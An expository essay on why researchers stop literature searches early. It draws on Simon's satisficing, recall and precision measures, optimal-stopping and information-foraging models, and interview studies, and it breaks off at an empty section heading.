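# Satisficing in literature search: why researchers stop early and what exhaustive automated search changes

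## What satisficing is, and how the completeness of a search is measured

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set standard and then stopping, rather than looking for the best one. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, coined the word in the 1950s by combining "satisfy" and "suffice". He had business managers, house sellers and chess players in mind, but researchers satisfice too. Someone starting on a new question searches for published work on it, reads part of what turns up, and at some point decides that this is enough. Literature search is an awkward case for Simon's theory because whether that was a good decision depends partly on papers the researcher never saw.

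### Simon's account

Economists of the time usually assumed that a decision maker knows the available options, knows what each would lead to, and can rank the results from worst to best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do these calculations. He proposed a simpler model in which the chooser sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory instead of giving each one a precise value. In his example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so any offer of at least that much is satisfactory. A satisficer accepts an option only if it meets such a standard, which psychologists already called the aspiration level.

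Simon's first reply to the objection that any sensible seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 was that offers may arrive one after another, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before hearing the next. In that situation, the satisficer takes the first acceptable offer. Simon saw the same habit in chess players, who generally play a forced mate when they find one, without checking whether another move also mates. Settling for a good move saves a great deal of work. Simon tried the procedure on two middle-game positions, where sixteen moves might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, and needed to examine fewer than 100 in each.

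The aspiration level changes with experience. It rises when people find satisfactory options easily and falls when they find none, so a search that looked hopeless may end because the standard has dropped to meet the options. Simon also said that people consider only some of the options that exist and can adjust how many they consider. Those who keep failing can widen the set instead of lowering their standard, and those who find good options easily can narrow it. Simon called searchers more persistent the more they rely on widening the set.

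Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in 1956, in "Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment"; the 1955 paper does not use it. The 1956 paper shifted the focus from the chooser to the environment. *Models of Environment* (Miłkowski, 2016) counts the environment among the most important factors in Simon's thinking about limited rationality. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon linked the environment to the aspiration level, which rises where good alternatives are plentiful and falls where they are scarce.

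Maximizing means looking for the best option. A maximizer need not examine every option, since searching takes time and effort. In the economist George Stigler's 1961 account of shopping for a used car, the buyer searches until the cost of searching further equals the expected return. Formal models of optimal stopping calculate where that point is. Simon objected in his Nobel lecture that such a buyer has to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated for full calculation. A satisficer only has to compare the option at hand with a standard. Simon allowed that in the long run an aspiration level that keeps adjusting might even lead to the same choices as the full calculation.

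Simon at first saw satisficing as a second-best method for people who cannot do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him on people who satisfice "because they have not the wits to maximize". Later research is more favorable. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than sixty years of it and separates choices under risk, where the odds are known, from choices under uncertainty, where they are not. Satisficing typically does worse than optimizing under risk, but it can be highly effective under uncertainty. A literature search is much more like the uncertain case, since the researcher doesn't know the odds that the next database holds something important.

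Satisficing also differs from laziness and carelessness. A lazy searcher stops when bored, whatever has turned up, while a satisficer who has found nothing good enough either keeps going or revises the aspiration level. A careless searcher accepts a paper without really checking it, but a satisficer can set a very high aspiration level and check papers against it scrupulously. One can fairly criticize a satisficer for setting the level too low, but that criticism applies to the chosen level rather than the method.

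### Recall and precision

In a literature search, a researcher queries a database and then screens the results, judging each retrieved record as relevant or not. A stopping rule is the condition under which a searcher, human or machine, ends the search. Simon's satisficer stops at the first option that meets the aspiration level. An exhaustive search is intended to find every relevant document, whether or not it succeeds. Systematic reviews, a familiar form of research in medicine, use exhaustive searches that follow a written protocol meant to find all eligible studies.

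"Exhaustive" therefore describes an intention, and judging the result takes a measurement. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, give the two usual ones. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search has found. Precision is the share of the documents found that are relevant. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto, in *Retrieval Evaluation*, write R for the set of relevant documents and A for the set that the search returned:

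recall = |R ∩ A| / |R|

precision = |R ∩ A| / |A|

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of relevant documents found, but different denominators. The difficulty in measuring completeness comes entirely from recall's denominator, the total number of relevant documents that exist.

Suppose 200 relevant papers exist on some question. A researcher collects 40 papers, reads them, and judges 30 to be relevant. Precision is 30/40, or 75%, and recall is 30/200, or 15%. The researcher can calculate precision from the 40 collected papers, but recall also requires the total number of relevant papers, which the researcher can't get from those 40. The same 30 relevant papers would mean a recall of 75% if only 40 relevant papers existed and 3% if there were 1,000, and the search would have felt the same in each case.

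Blair and Maron measured how far this can mislead people who are trying hard. They studied STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, on a collection of just under 40,000 documents (some 350,000 pages) used for the defense in a large corporate lawsuit. Two lawyers wrote requests, which two paralegals who knew the case turned into queries. The lawyers could ask for further searches as often as they liked. They had specified that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied. The researchers then sampled documents that the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers judge their relevance without knowing where they came from.

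Across 40 requests, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The recall figure is an upper bound, because the researchers sampled only the parts of the remaining collection they expected to be rich in relevant documents.

The result astonished the lawyers, who had seen only the retrieved documents, about four in five of which were relevant. Blair and Maron wondered whether the lawyers were mistaking precision for recall, so they checked whether precision was unusually high in searches that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt. It was somewhat higher, at 85.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

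Searching longer did not guarantee a complete search either. When the researchers looked for documents about a device the lawyers called "trap correction", they found that other people had written about it as the "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and in another city, where engineers had tested it, it was called the "air truck". After more than 40 hours on this one device, the researchers stopped because they ran out of time, with no reason to think they had found everything.

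The 20% figure can't be assumed to apply to researchers today, because it comes from searches of a lawsuit's files, rather than scientific literature, with a word-matching program from 1985. But the lawyers were in the same position as the researcher with 40 papers on the desk. Finding out how complete their searches were took six months, eight people and almost half a million dollars.

Designers of automated stopping rules also don't know how many relevant documents exist. Many of their rules aim for a target recall, such as 70% of the relevant documents. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) tests a rule that stops as soon as 70% have been found, but only as a yardstick, because using it requires knowing every relevant document in advance. Rules that work in practice have to estimate the total or rely on some other sign of when to stop.

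Simon's house seller can judge an offer by comparing it with $15,000, and a researcher can judge a single paper against a standard in the same way. But if the standard is "I have read most of what matters", the researcher has to judge the whole reading list, and its completeness depends on the papers missing from it. The researcher can't see those, and can only go by something visible, such as how many papers are on the list or how good they seem.

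Experience does little to correct this either. A seller who let the house go too cheaply may hear next month what the neighbors got, but a researcher may never hear of a paper they missed. Simon's second adjustment, in which searchers look beyond their usual options when they are failing to find good ones, makes the problem worse if he was right about it. A researcher with 30 good papers can't see any failure, and so has no particular reason to try another database or another field's vocabulary, however many of the other 170 papers are there.

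### What the search is for

How much the missing papers matter depends on why the researcher was searching. In a second 2026 paper, *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, Fletcher and Stevenson give the examples of a patent examiner and a medical reviewer. The examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, and one earlier document describing it is enough to reject the application, even if the search results contain dozens more.

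A researcher who needs only one usable answer, such as a tested questionnaire or a proof of a lemma, is in the same position as the examiner. Recall of 15% may be ample, and 1% is enough if it includes the right paper. Ordinary satisficing works well here because the searcher can inspect the result they accept.

The medical reviewer wants a fair picture of the evidence, since no single study is enough to show whether a treatment works or a test is accurate. Each relevant study refines the estimate, but a fair picture may not need high recall. In experiments with reviews of diagnostic tests, Fletcher and Stevenson tried a stopping rule on 135 sets of results. The rule ends screening once the running estimate of a test's accuracy is more than a margin of error away from a chosen threshold. For false positive rates, the conclusion matched the one from all the available studies in 97% of cases,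 at an average recall of 31%. For sensitivity (the share of ill people the test detects), it matched in 93% of cases, at an average recall of 42%.

Those figures are encouraging for anyone who stops early, but each case only tested whether the test fell above or below a threshold. A reader who wants to know how accurate the test is, or for which patients it fails, could need to read much more. The documents also came from a ready-made collection, so the results don't cover studies that the original search missed. In the 200-paper example, the researcher cannot tell by rereading the 30 papers whether they broadly resemble the other 170. The 30 would give a slanted picture if, for instance, they all came from one school of thought and the 170 came from its critics.

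The most demanding purpose of a search is to show that something does not exist. A researcher may want to write that nobody has tried a certain method, or an inventor's adviser may want to be sure that no earlier patent blocks the invention. No document can establish this, so the searcher has only failed searches as evidence and must decide how much they prove.

For the patent case, Fletcher and Stevenson give a formula. Let b₀ be the searcher's initial belief, as a probability, that a relevant document exists. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chance that each document examined would turn out relevant, supposing that relevant ones do exist. After d documents with no success, the belief becomes

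b = b₀M / (b₀M + 1 − b₀), where M = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_d).

A searcher starts out 50% confident that a relevant document exists, then examines ten documents and finds none. If each had a 20% chance of being relevant, that confidence falls to about 10%. If each had a 2% chance, it falls only to about 45%. Finding nothing in unlikely places is very weak evidence that nothing exists, and even a long run of failures in likely places never brings the searcher's confidence quite to zero.

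These chances are estimates, and a researcher can easily get them wrong. Ten queries in the vocabulary of one's own field have little chance of finding a paper that uses different words, as the "air truck" documents did, even though they may feel like a thorough check. The researcher with 30 papers who writes that nobody has tried the method is also making a claim about the other 170, any one of which could make it false.

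## Models of when to stop searching

Each paper a researcher opens takes time but might be better than any found so far. Economists have calculated how long a searcher should continue, given the time each look takes and the odds of finding something good. Their answer is so similar to satisficing that some people think satisficing is just sensible economizing.

### What one more look is worth

In *The Economics of Information*, Stigler (1961) considered shoppers who face different prices for the same product. In February 1959, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. In Stigler's simplest example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. A second visit lowers the expected minimum price by 25 cents, a third by another 12.5 cents, and a fourth by about 6 cents. If each visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should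 stop after three. Searching longer is worthwhile when prices vary more or the purchase is larger.

This buyer in effect settles on the number of visits in advance. It is better to decide after each visit, since a first quote of $2 makes the rest of the trip pointless. McMillan and Rothschild (1994), in *Search*, derive the rule for this step-by-step version. The searcher pays a fixed cost for each look, and each look reveals one item at random from a known distribution of values. Call the cost c, the value of the next item X, and the value of the best item so far z. One more look gains the searcher X − z if the new item is better and nothing if it isn't, so the expected gain is E[max(X − z, 0)]. The better the item in hand, the smaller this gain. At one particular value of z, the gain exactly equals the cost:

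c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

This value of z is the reservation value. A searcher should keep looking while the best item found so far is worth less than z, and stop once it is worth more.

The formula covers only the next look, but McMillan and Rothschild show that a searcher doesn't need to plan further ahead as long as the cost and the distribution stay the same. Under those conditions, an item that wasn't good enough before still isn't, so the searcher never wants to go back for something they turned down.

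Suppose the values of papers are spread evenly between 0 (useless) and 1 (as good as a paper could be). The next paper beats z with probability 1 − z, and when it does, it beats it by (1 − z)/2 on average. So

c = (1 − z)²/2, which gives z = 1 − √(2c).

If examining a paper costs 0.02, or one-fiftieth of the value of a perfect paper, z is 0.8. One paper in five is that good, so the researcher examines about 5 papers on average. If the cost falls to 0.0002, z rises to 0.98 and the researcher examines about 50. This hundredfold fall in cost makes the search ten times as long and reduces its total cost from 0.1 to 0.01, but raises the average value of the chosen paper only from 0.9 to 0.99.

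The benefit is small because values have a ceiling, and 0.9 is already close to it. Easier search helps much more if most papers have little value and a few have a great deal. If values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no ceiling, the expected number of looks is 1/c, or 50 when c is 0.02 and 5,000 when c is 0.0002. The researcher then looks at a hundred times as many papers for the same total effort, and the chosen paper is worth nearly twice as much on average (about 9.5 instead of 4.9). How far a researcher should take advantage of easier search therefore depends on how good the rare best papers are, which is hard to know before finding them.

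### Choosing where to look

A researcher also has to choose between sources. In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagines Pandora facing a row of closed boxes, each with its own opening cost and distribution of possible rewards. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only the best reward. Her best plan is to calculate a reservation value for each box separately, open the boxes in order from the highest value to the lowest, and stop when the best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

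The best option to try first can be one that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and will save either 55 or 100, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. Allowing for interest, alpha is worth 55.5 on its own and omega only 19.7. Yet the expected value is slightly higher if the department starts with omega (56.3) than with alpha (55.9). If omega succeeds, the department doesn't need to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available. A box's reservation value doesn't depend on how bad its worst outcomes are, because Pandora can always fall back on something else.

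A researcher's usual database is something like alpha. An unfamiliar field can be like omega, because it probably contains nothing useful but might contain a solution far better than any in the usual database. Weitzman's rule can then favor searching the unfamiliar field first, but only if the researcher has time for both. Weitzman points out that alpha is the better choice for someone who can try only one, so a researcher with a deadline has good reason to stay with the usual database.

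The long shot also has to offer a bigger prize. If a success is worth the same amount R in every box, and box i has probability pᵢ of success and costs cᵢ to open, its reservation value is R − cᵢ/pᵢ. The searcher should then start with the box that has the highest chance of success per dollar. For a researcher who needs one particular fact, that will usually be a familiar database.

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995), written at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, compared people looking for information with animals looking for food, weighing the value of what they gain against the effort of getting it. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) developed this comparison into models of information "patches", where useful items cluster; "scent", the cues people use to judge a source before opening it; and "diet", the choice of which items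 to pursue.

The theory of patches relies on the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. An animal picking berries from a bush finds them more slowly as the bush empties, and at some point it should walk to another. For a researcher, let g(t) be the number of useful papers found after t hours in one source, and let τ be the hours it takes to get started in the next. If all the sources are alike, the researcher collects papers fastest overall by making g(t)/(t + τ) as large as possible, which happens when

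g′(t) = g(t)/(t + τ).

The left side is the current yield, and the right side is the average yield with travel included. The researcher should leave when the current yield has fallen to that average.

Suppose g(t) = 10√t, so that the first hour brings 10 papers and the next three hours bring 10 more. The best length of stay then equals the travel time between sources. A researcher who can switch sources in 15 minutes should spend 15 minutes in each and will collect 10 papers an hour overall. If switching takes four hours, the researcher should stay for four hours and will collect only 2.5 an hour overall. This second researcher stays until the source is yielding only 2.5 papers an hour, whereas the first leaves when the yield falls to 10.

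A specialist entering an unfamiliar field has to learn its vocabulary and find out which journals and authors to trust. The theorem therefore predicts that specialists will stay in their own literature long after the yield has become poor, and that they are right to do so if they want the most papers per hour. They should also stay a long time in any new field they enter. Anything that makes entering a field easier should make them leave their own literature sooner and search more fields.

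This assumes that the specialist knows what other sources yield. In their own field, a title and an author's name may be enough to judge a paper, but in another field the same cues are much less informative. A specialist who has never searched a field can only guess at its yield, and if the guess is too low, they won't search it, so they won't discover the mistake.

### Is satisficing only optimizing with search costs?

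In practice, a reservation value works like an aspiration level, since the searcher takes the first item that reaches it. Simon himself worked out an optimal version in the appendix to his 1955 paper, where a house seller receives an offer each day from a known distribution and sets the acceptance price that maximizes the expected result. Artinger and colleagues credit this as the first model of search under risk and note that the best strategy in such models is often a form of satisficing. Their examples include the secretary problem, in which an employer who wants the best candidate interviews them in random order and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer's best strategy is to reject about the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of them.

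*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper, argues that satisficers are simply optimizers who take the effort of searching into account. It calls the case for genuine satisficing "moribund" when the chooser already has all the options, and finds the arguments for satisficing more plausible when the chooser still has to search for the best one. Literature search is a case of the second kind.

One objection is that working out a reservation value also takes effort. A thorough optimizer would take that effort into account and ask how much calculating is worthwhile, but answering that takes further calculation, and so on forever. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, sets out this regress as a series of decision problems. For a researcher, the basic problem would be which papers to rely on. The next level up would be how to search for them, then how to choose a way of searching,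 and so on.

Some theorists have tried to show mathematically that this endless series of problems converges on an answer. Thorstad doubts that people with limited time face anything like it. Simon's simpler reply was to call behavior rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Thorstad objects that this forces the same verdict on an action and the deliberation behind it, and prefers to judge them separately. A researcher might then be right to use a quick rule of thumb for stopping, yet wrong to rely on the reading list it produced.

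The regress is weak support for satisficing. It shows that nobody can optimize at every level, but a researcher could still do one rough calculation and go no further. With the formula for evenly spread values, that takes about a minute.

Knowing what numbers to put into such a model is much harder. Simon pointed out that the house seller needs "virtually complete information" about the distribution of future offers to set the best acceptance price, but hardly any to act on that price once it is set. Stigler admitted a similar problem, which he left for others to solve. A buyer entering "a wholly new market" has no idea how much prices vary and therefore no idea how long to search.

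Economists have since solved part of this problem by letting the searcher learn about the distribution while searching. McMillan and Rothschild note that the best rule may then no longer be a simple threshold. For example, finding a middling paper in an unfamiliar database might be a good reason to continue, because it suggests that the database has better ones, while finding a poor paper might be a reason to give up. But Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, finds that simple reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules, even when the searcher can choose among several different sources. A searcher can therefore optimize without knowing the distribution at the start, but still needs some idea of what it might be, and a researcher may lack even that for a field they have never heard of.

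Artinger and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two research traditions that go back to Simon and have largely ignored each other. Economists who study choices under risk measure satisficing against the best possible strategy. Researchers who study uncertainty, or problems too large to solve exactly, identify the rules people use and test them against rival rules on new data. Literature search mostly involves uncertainty, though searching a familiar database is fairly close to risk.

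The survey's explanation for why simple rules can win under uncertainty has nothing to do with saving effort. It splits the error in a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

Bias is error from using a rule that doesn't fit the situation. Variance is error from estimating the rule's settings from a limited, possibly misleading sample. Simple rules often have more bias, but they tend to have less variance because they need fewer estimates. Under risk there is nothing to estimate, so only bias remains and satisficing usually does worse than optimizing. With little data and much to estimate, a crude rule can beat a sophisticated one even if thinking takes no effort.

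As evidence, the survey cites a simple rule that predicts customers will buy again if they have bought something within a set number of days. In a comparison across 60 datasets, this rule was the best single strategy for predicting future events such as purchases, ahead of machine-learning methods that used much more information. In another comparison, across 63 datasets, simple rules lost their advantage as the amount of training data grew.

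If that is right, satisficing can't just be optimizing that accounts for the effort of searching, because the simple rules were more accurate even when that effort was ignored. But none of these tests involved deciding when to stop reading. A researcher new to a topic has very little data, so a crude stopping rule may well do better than a careful calculation from guessed numbers. A researcher with records of many past searches would have less reason to prefer the crude rule.

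### What people do when they know the odds

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested whether people search the way Simon described. They showed New York University students lists of 10, 20 or 40 dollar amounts and let them keep the one they chose. Each amount was a sum written out in words, with either three or seven additions and subtractions, so finding its value took some work. The students saw a graph of the distribution, which was exponential, so most amounts were small (the average was about $4) and a few were large.

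In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best amount almost 38% of the time and fell short of it by an average of $3.12 a round, or 17%. When choosing among 10 easy sums, they missed it 7% of the time. With 40 hard sums, they missed it 65% of the time and fell short by an average of $7.12.

A wrong final choice doesn't show whether the student stopped early or miscalculated. In a second experiment, with 76 students, Caplin and colleagues paid each student according to the amount they had selected at a random moment within two minutes. Students therefore had a reason to keep their best find selected throughout, and the researchers could see how each search went. Most students moved from lower amounts to higher ones, as people do when they work out one option at a time. They tended to continue when their best amount was below a certain level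 and to stop when it was above. With a single level for each type of list, this rule fitted about 86% of decisions with easy sums and 78% with hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Students who found a large amount early stopped early, so they weren't searching for a fixed time.

These levels only partly matched the optimal ones. Students settled for less when the sums were harder, as they should if each look takes more effort. But their levels also rose with the length of the list, which doesn't affect the optimal reservation value. For easy sums, the level was $9.54 with 10 options, $11.18 with 20 and $15.54 with 40. The first experiment showed the same pattern, with levels rising from $10.05 to $16.38. By the reservation-value formula, those levels would be optimal only if the effort of doing each sum were equivalent to losing roughly 30 cents in a short list and 7 cents in a long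 one, although the sums were equally hard.

Students in the second experiment should also have become less demanding over time, since later finds were less likely to count, but Caplin and colleagues found little sign of this. They suggest that the students may have been using a rule of thumb that works adequately in many situations, as Simon proposed, and may have brought to the laboratory a habit of searching longer when there is more to choose from. That habit makes sense in everyday life, where people don't know the distribution in advance and can learn what is available by searching.

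Other evidence falls between the two theories. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011), in *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure*, tracked people's eyes as they chose quickly between options. People were good at choosing the best of the items they had seen, and their stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing. They also looked more often at certain parts of the display, which biased their choices. Caplin and colleagues saw a similar effect. The 53% of students who worked from the top of the screen to the bottom did worse when the best amount was near the bottom.

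If people search like this with a graph of the odds in front of them, researchers are unlikely to calculate reservation values in a literature whose odds nobody has measured. The experiments support Simon's description of how people stop, but they can't show how well stopping that way works for literature. Caplin and colleagues knew the value of every option, including those the students never looked at, whereas nobody knows the value of the papers a researcher leaves unread.

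### When the searcher wants a whole set of papers

These models suit a researcher who needs only one usable answer. A medical reviewer, however, wants every relevant study, and Weitzman warned that Pandora's rule "does not readily generalize" to other kinds of problem.

Much of what Weitzman lists as missing from his model is present in a literature search. The model assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, but papers cite each other, and a good find in one journal suggests that there may be more there. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favor boxes whose contents are closely related to those of other boxes, because opening one reveals something about the rest. This may be one reason to begin with a review article, which might not answer the question but shows where to look next. The model also doesn't allow for new boxes turning up during the search,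 as they do whenever a reference list mentions an unfamiliar journal.

A reviewer collecting a set of papers can still weigh screening time against the value of the papers found. Suppose screening a record takes c minutes, each relevant paper is worth v minutes of the reviewer's time, and the next record has probability p of being relevant. Screening that record is worthwhile if pv is greater than c, or p is greater than c/v. If screening takes one minute and a relevant paper is worth 50, the reviewer should continue until the next record has less than a 1 in 50 chance of being relevant. This is closer to foraging than to Pandora's problem, because every relevant paper adds value.

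Both v and p are hard to estimate, however. The value of another study depends on what the reviewer has already found. A tenth trial may add little if it agrees with the first nine, but could change the conclusion if it contradicts them. The reviewer can estimate p from recent results, but search engines usually put the most promising records first, so those results aren't a random sample of what remains. A falling yield may mean that the relevant papers are running out, or only that the query has stopped finding them.

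This rule doesn't use the total number of relevant papers. A reviewer can therefore apply it without knowing the total, but a reviewer who follows it correctly still learns very little about recall. The researcher in the earlier example, who found 30 of 200 relevant papers, could have screened one database until the yield fell below one in 50 and stopped exactly when the rule required. If the other 170 papers were in databases the researcher never opened, they would not have affected the yield or the point at which the search ended.

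## How researchers decide that they have enough

When researchers explain why they stopped searching, they mention deadlines, page limits, seeing the same titles again, and a sense that they now understand the subject. Few say they compared the value of the next paper with the effort of finding it.

### What students and faculty say

In *What is enough?*, Prabha, Connaway and colleagues (2007) held eight focus groups with 31 faculty members, 19 graduate students and 28 undergraduates. They asked participants to remember a thorough search and explain why they stopped, then sorted the answers into quantitative and qualitative criteria.

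The students' quantitative criteria came mostly from their assignments. They stopped when they had the required number of sources or enough material for the required number of pages, when they had answered all their questions, or when time ran out. One graduate student had to find ten sources that were peer-reviewed or from journals. Students also used qualitative criteria, stopping when the information seemed accurate, when several sources repeated it, when they had enough to write the report, or when they understood the concept.

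For faculty, the main quantitative criterion was time. One said that if an article he wanted for a grant proposal wasn't easily available, he left it out of the bibliography. Their qualitative criteria varied more. Some stopped when they had tried every synonym in every combination, some when they had a representative sample that included current work, and some when the same information kept recurring. A music scholar writing a biography stopped after finding about fifty boxes of material at the Library of Congress that covered the subject's whole life. Others considered the search finished once they had dealt with comments from colleagues, journal reviewers or the publisher.

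People remembered all of these searches as thorough, yet only a few of the criteria have much to do with recall. Trying every synonym can improve recall, and so can asking colleagues, who may know of a paper the author missed. But colleagues in the same field probably read the same journals, so they are likely to have missed some of the same papers. Prabha and colleagues warn that their sample is too small to generalize from, and people's memories of why they stopped may also be unreliable.

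People can stop searching without believing that they have enough. Berryman (2006), in *What defines 'enough' information?*, interviewed 21 Australian policy workers, whose deadlines often forced them to stop before they were satisfied. One admitted that some of the briefings they sent "aren't very good" and that useful information sometimes turned up a few days too late. A framework for the document helped the workers judge whether they had enough. With an outline, they could check whether there was enough material to write each part and justify including it.

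Many researchers probably do something similar when they draft an introduction. They can see from an outline which headings have nothing under them, but not whether a heading is missing. A researcher who has never come across a rival explanation, for example, won't have left a space for it.

The policy workers also revised their frameworks as they went. Prabha and colleagues describe an earlier study of arts administrators, none of whom had set criteria in advance for when to move on. They moved on when they felt comfortable with what they had or when time ran out. Simon's house seller, by contrast, knows the acceptable price before the first offer arrives. If the standard forms during the search, early finds can influence what the searcher later considers enough.

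### What researchers think they are missing

*Search persistence and failure on the web* (Mansourian and Ford, 2007) reports interviews with 37 academic staff, research staff and research students about information they might have missed. *Information Visibility on the Web and Conceptions of Success and Failure* (Mansourian, 2006) gives a fuller account of interviews in three biology-related departments at the University of Sheffield. The interviewees generally knew they missed things, and this worried them.

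Interviewees could occasionally check how much a search had missed. One searched Web of Science for a doctoral student's papers and found two, but he happened to know that the student had written seven. For most searches, researchers don't know how many papers there are to find. Another interviewee guessed that his searches covered about 70% of what was there, but wasn't sure how important the missing 30% might be.

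Mansourian and Ford classify the possible loss by how much the searcher thinks is missing and how important it seems. They classify searches by how likely the searcher thinks it is that something is missing and how hard he or she tries to find it. Putting the two classifications together gives four combinations:

| | Thinks little is missing, or can't tell | Thinks a lot is missing |
|---|---|---|
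| Low importance, little effort | Inconsequential loss; perfunctory search | Tolerable loss; minimalist search |
| High importance, much effort | Damaging loss; nervous search | Disastrous loss; extensive search |

Perfunctory searchers do a simple search and assume it has found everything important. One interviewee said that if Google didn't find something, "I trust it is not out there." Minimalist searchers know they are probably missing a good deal but have enough for the job. One compared this to picking "low hanging fruit" and not bothering with a ladder for the apples at the top of the tree.

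Researchers search extensively when missing something could be disastrous. An interviewee whose group was moving into new scientific areas said that a missed paper might contain the one fact that would have led to a new hypothesis. When publishing or applying for a grant in such an area, he said, "you can not afford to miss any information."

The match is weakest for nervous searches, because a damaging loss involves a few important items, while nervous searchers often have no idea how much they are missing. One said he didn't know when to give up, because he couldn't tell whether the information didn't exist or he had searched badly.

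A searcher's effort depends partly on a guess about papers they haven't seen. Mansourian found that when people knew less about a topic, they were less certain whether they had missed something. Specialists may therefore feel most confident in their own field, even when its usual sources don't cover some of the relevant work. Mansourian didn't measure recall, so we can't tell from the interviews whether that confidence was justified.

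### Five rules for stopping

Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe (2007) tested whether people stop differently depending on what they are looking for. They asked 115 students to search the web for a television, a job, and a map of the battlefield of Fallen Timbers, which the students would have to draw from memory. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, repeated the experiment with 124 students, who described the battlefield instead of drawing it. In both experiments, students explained why they had stopped, and the researchers sorted the answers by five stopping rules. The last column shows how often students used each rule in the map search.

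| Rule | The searcher stops when | Example from a literature search | 2007 / 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list made beforehand is covered | A researcher wants a trial, a review and a critique, and finds one of each | 12% / 6% |
| Single criterion | One chosen point is settled | A researcher needs only the dose used in earlier trials | 3% / 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | The amount of information seems sufficient | Forty papers feel like enough for an introduction | 49% / 57% |
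| Difference threshold | New material adds nothing | The last five papers report nothing the earlier ones didn't | 7% / 11% |
| Representational stability | The overall picture stops changing | New papers add details but leave the researcher's view of the debate unchanged | 20% / 19% |

The last two rules are easy to confuse. Suppose a tenth trial tests a slightly different dose and gets the usual result. This trial adds information, so a researcher using the difference threshold would continue, but one using representational stability might stop because their overall understanding has not changed.

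When searching for a television, about 55% of students in 2007 and 54% in 2017 used a mental list to decide when to stop. They knew what mattered in a television before they started. When they searched for a map of an obscure battlefield, few knew what to expect, and about half stopped when they felt they had enough. A researcher reviewing an unfamiliar topic is probably closer to the students looking for the map, because it is hard to write a useful checklist for a literature before learning what the main disagreements are.

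This evidence is indirect because the students weren't reviewing research and may not have known exactly why they stopped. Gerhart and Windsor's three coders at first agreed only moderately on which rule an answer described. Still, the general pattern was similar ten years apart. All five rules rely only on what the searcher has already seen.

Irritation can also end a search. Prabha and colleagues cite a 1979 proposal by Kraft and Lee that people stop when they have as many relevant documents as they want, when they are disgusted by too many irrelevant ones, or at whichever of these points comes first. A badly worded query could therefore lead someone to stop early even if plenty of relevant papers exist. The searcher may conclude from the irrelevant results that the literature has little to offer.

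### Seeing the same papers again

Students and faculty told Prabha and colleagues that they stopped when information began to repeat. Libraries give similar advice. Williams College's *When should I stop searching?* tells students they can consider a literature review complete when the same books and articles keep appearing in search results and reference lists. It says they might still miss something, but calls the chance of missing anything really important "pretty slim".

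When two independent searches find mostly the same papers, they have probably found most of the relevant ones. Suppose 200 relevant papers exist and each search finds 30 of them at random. On average, the searches will have only 4.5 papers in common (30 × 30/200). If they have 27 in common, the same calculation suggests that only about 33 relevant papers exist (30 × 30/27) and that the searcher has found nearly all of them.

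But two searches by one person are seldom independent. If the second query is a slight rewording of the first, it may return 27 of the same papers whether the total is 33 or 1,000. Search engines add to the problem by ranking the papers that best match the wording first. Citation chasing, which means following a paper's references and the papers that cite it, can also lead back to the same papers when a group of authors mainly cite each other. Repetition is then a sign that the searcher has nearly exhausted one cluster of papers, and there may be others.

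The lawsuit Blair and Maron studied shows how easily a sensible query can stay inside one cluster of documents. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, so they searched for "accident" and relevant names. People who wrote critically about the event called it an accident, but those involved tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. Repeating the search with "accidents" or another name would mostly have retrieved the critics' documents and missed much of what the people involved had written. For another request, the searchers started with three key terms, and Blair and Maron later found 26 more words and phrases that retrieved relevant documents.

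Williams College partly addresses this by advising that students should first have searched all the relevant databases with a variety of keywords and subject headings, and followed citations in both directions. Repetition is then much stronger evidence that they have found enough. Even so, students have to decide which databases are relevant and which keywords to try, and they can only use words they know or come across.

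A lack of repetition is more informative than repetition. One of Mansourian's interviewees sometimes repeated a search a month or two later and got different material each time. He sensibly concluded that he had only ever seen part of the available material. Another interviewee, looking for companies that made equipment to measure air pollution, stopped after six or seven because he was finding no new ones. He thought they were probably representative, although for a while he had had a "lurking doubt" that he was missing some prominent companies. A different kind of source might have settled the doubt. If a trade directory had listed the same six or seven companies, that would have been better evidence than getting them again from a web search with similar words.

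### How wrong people can be about recall

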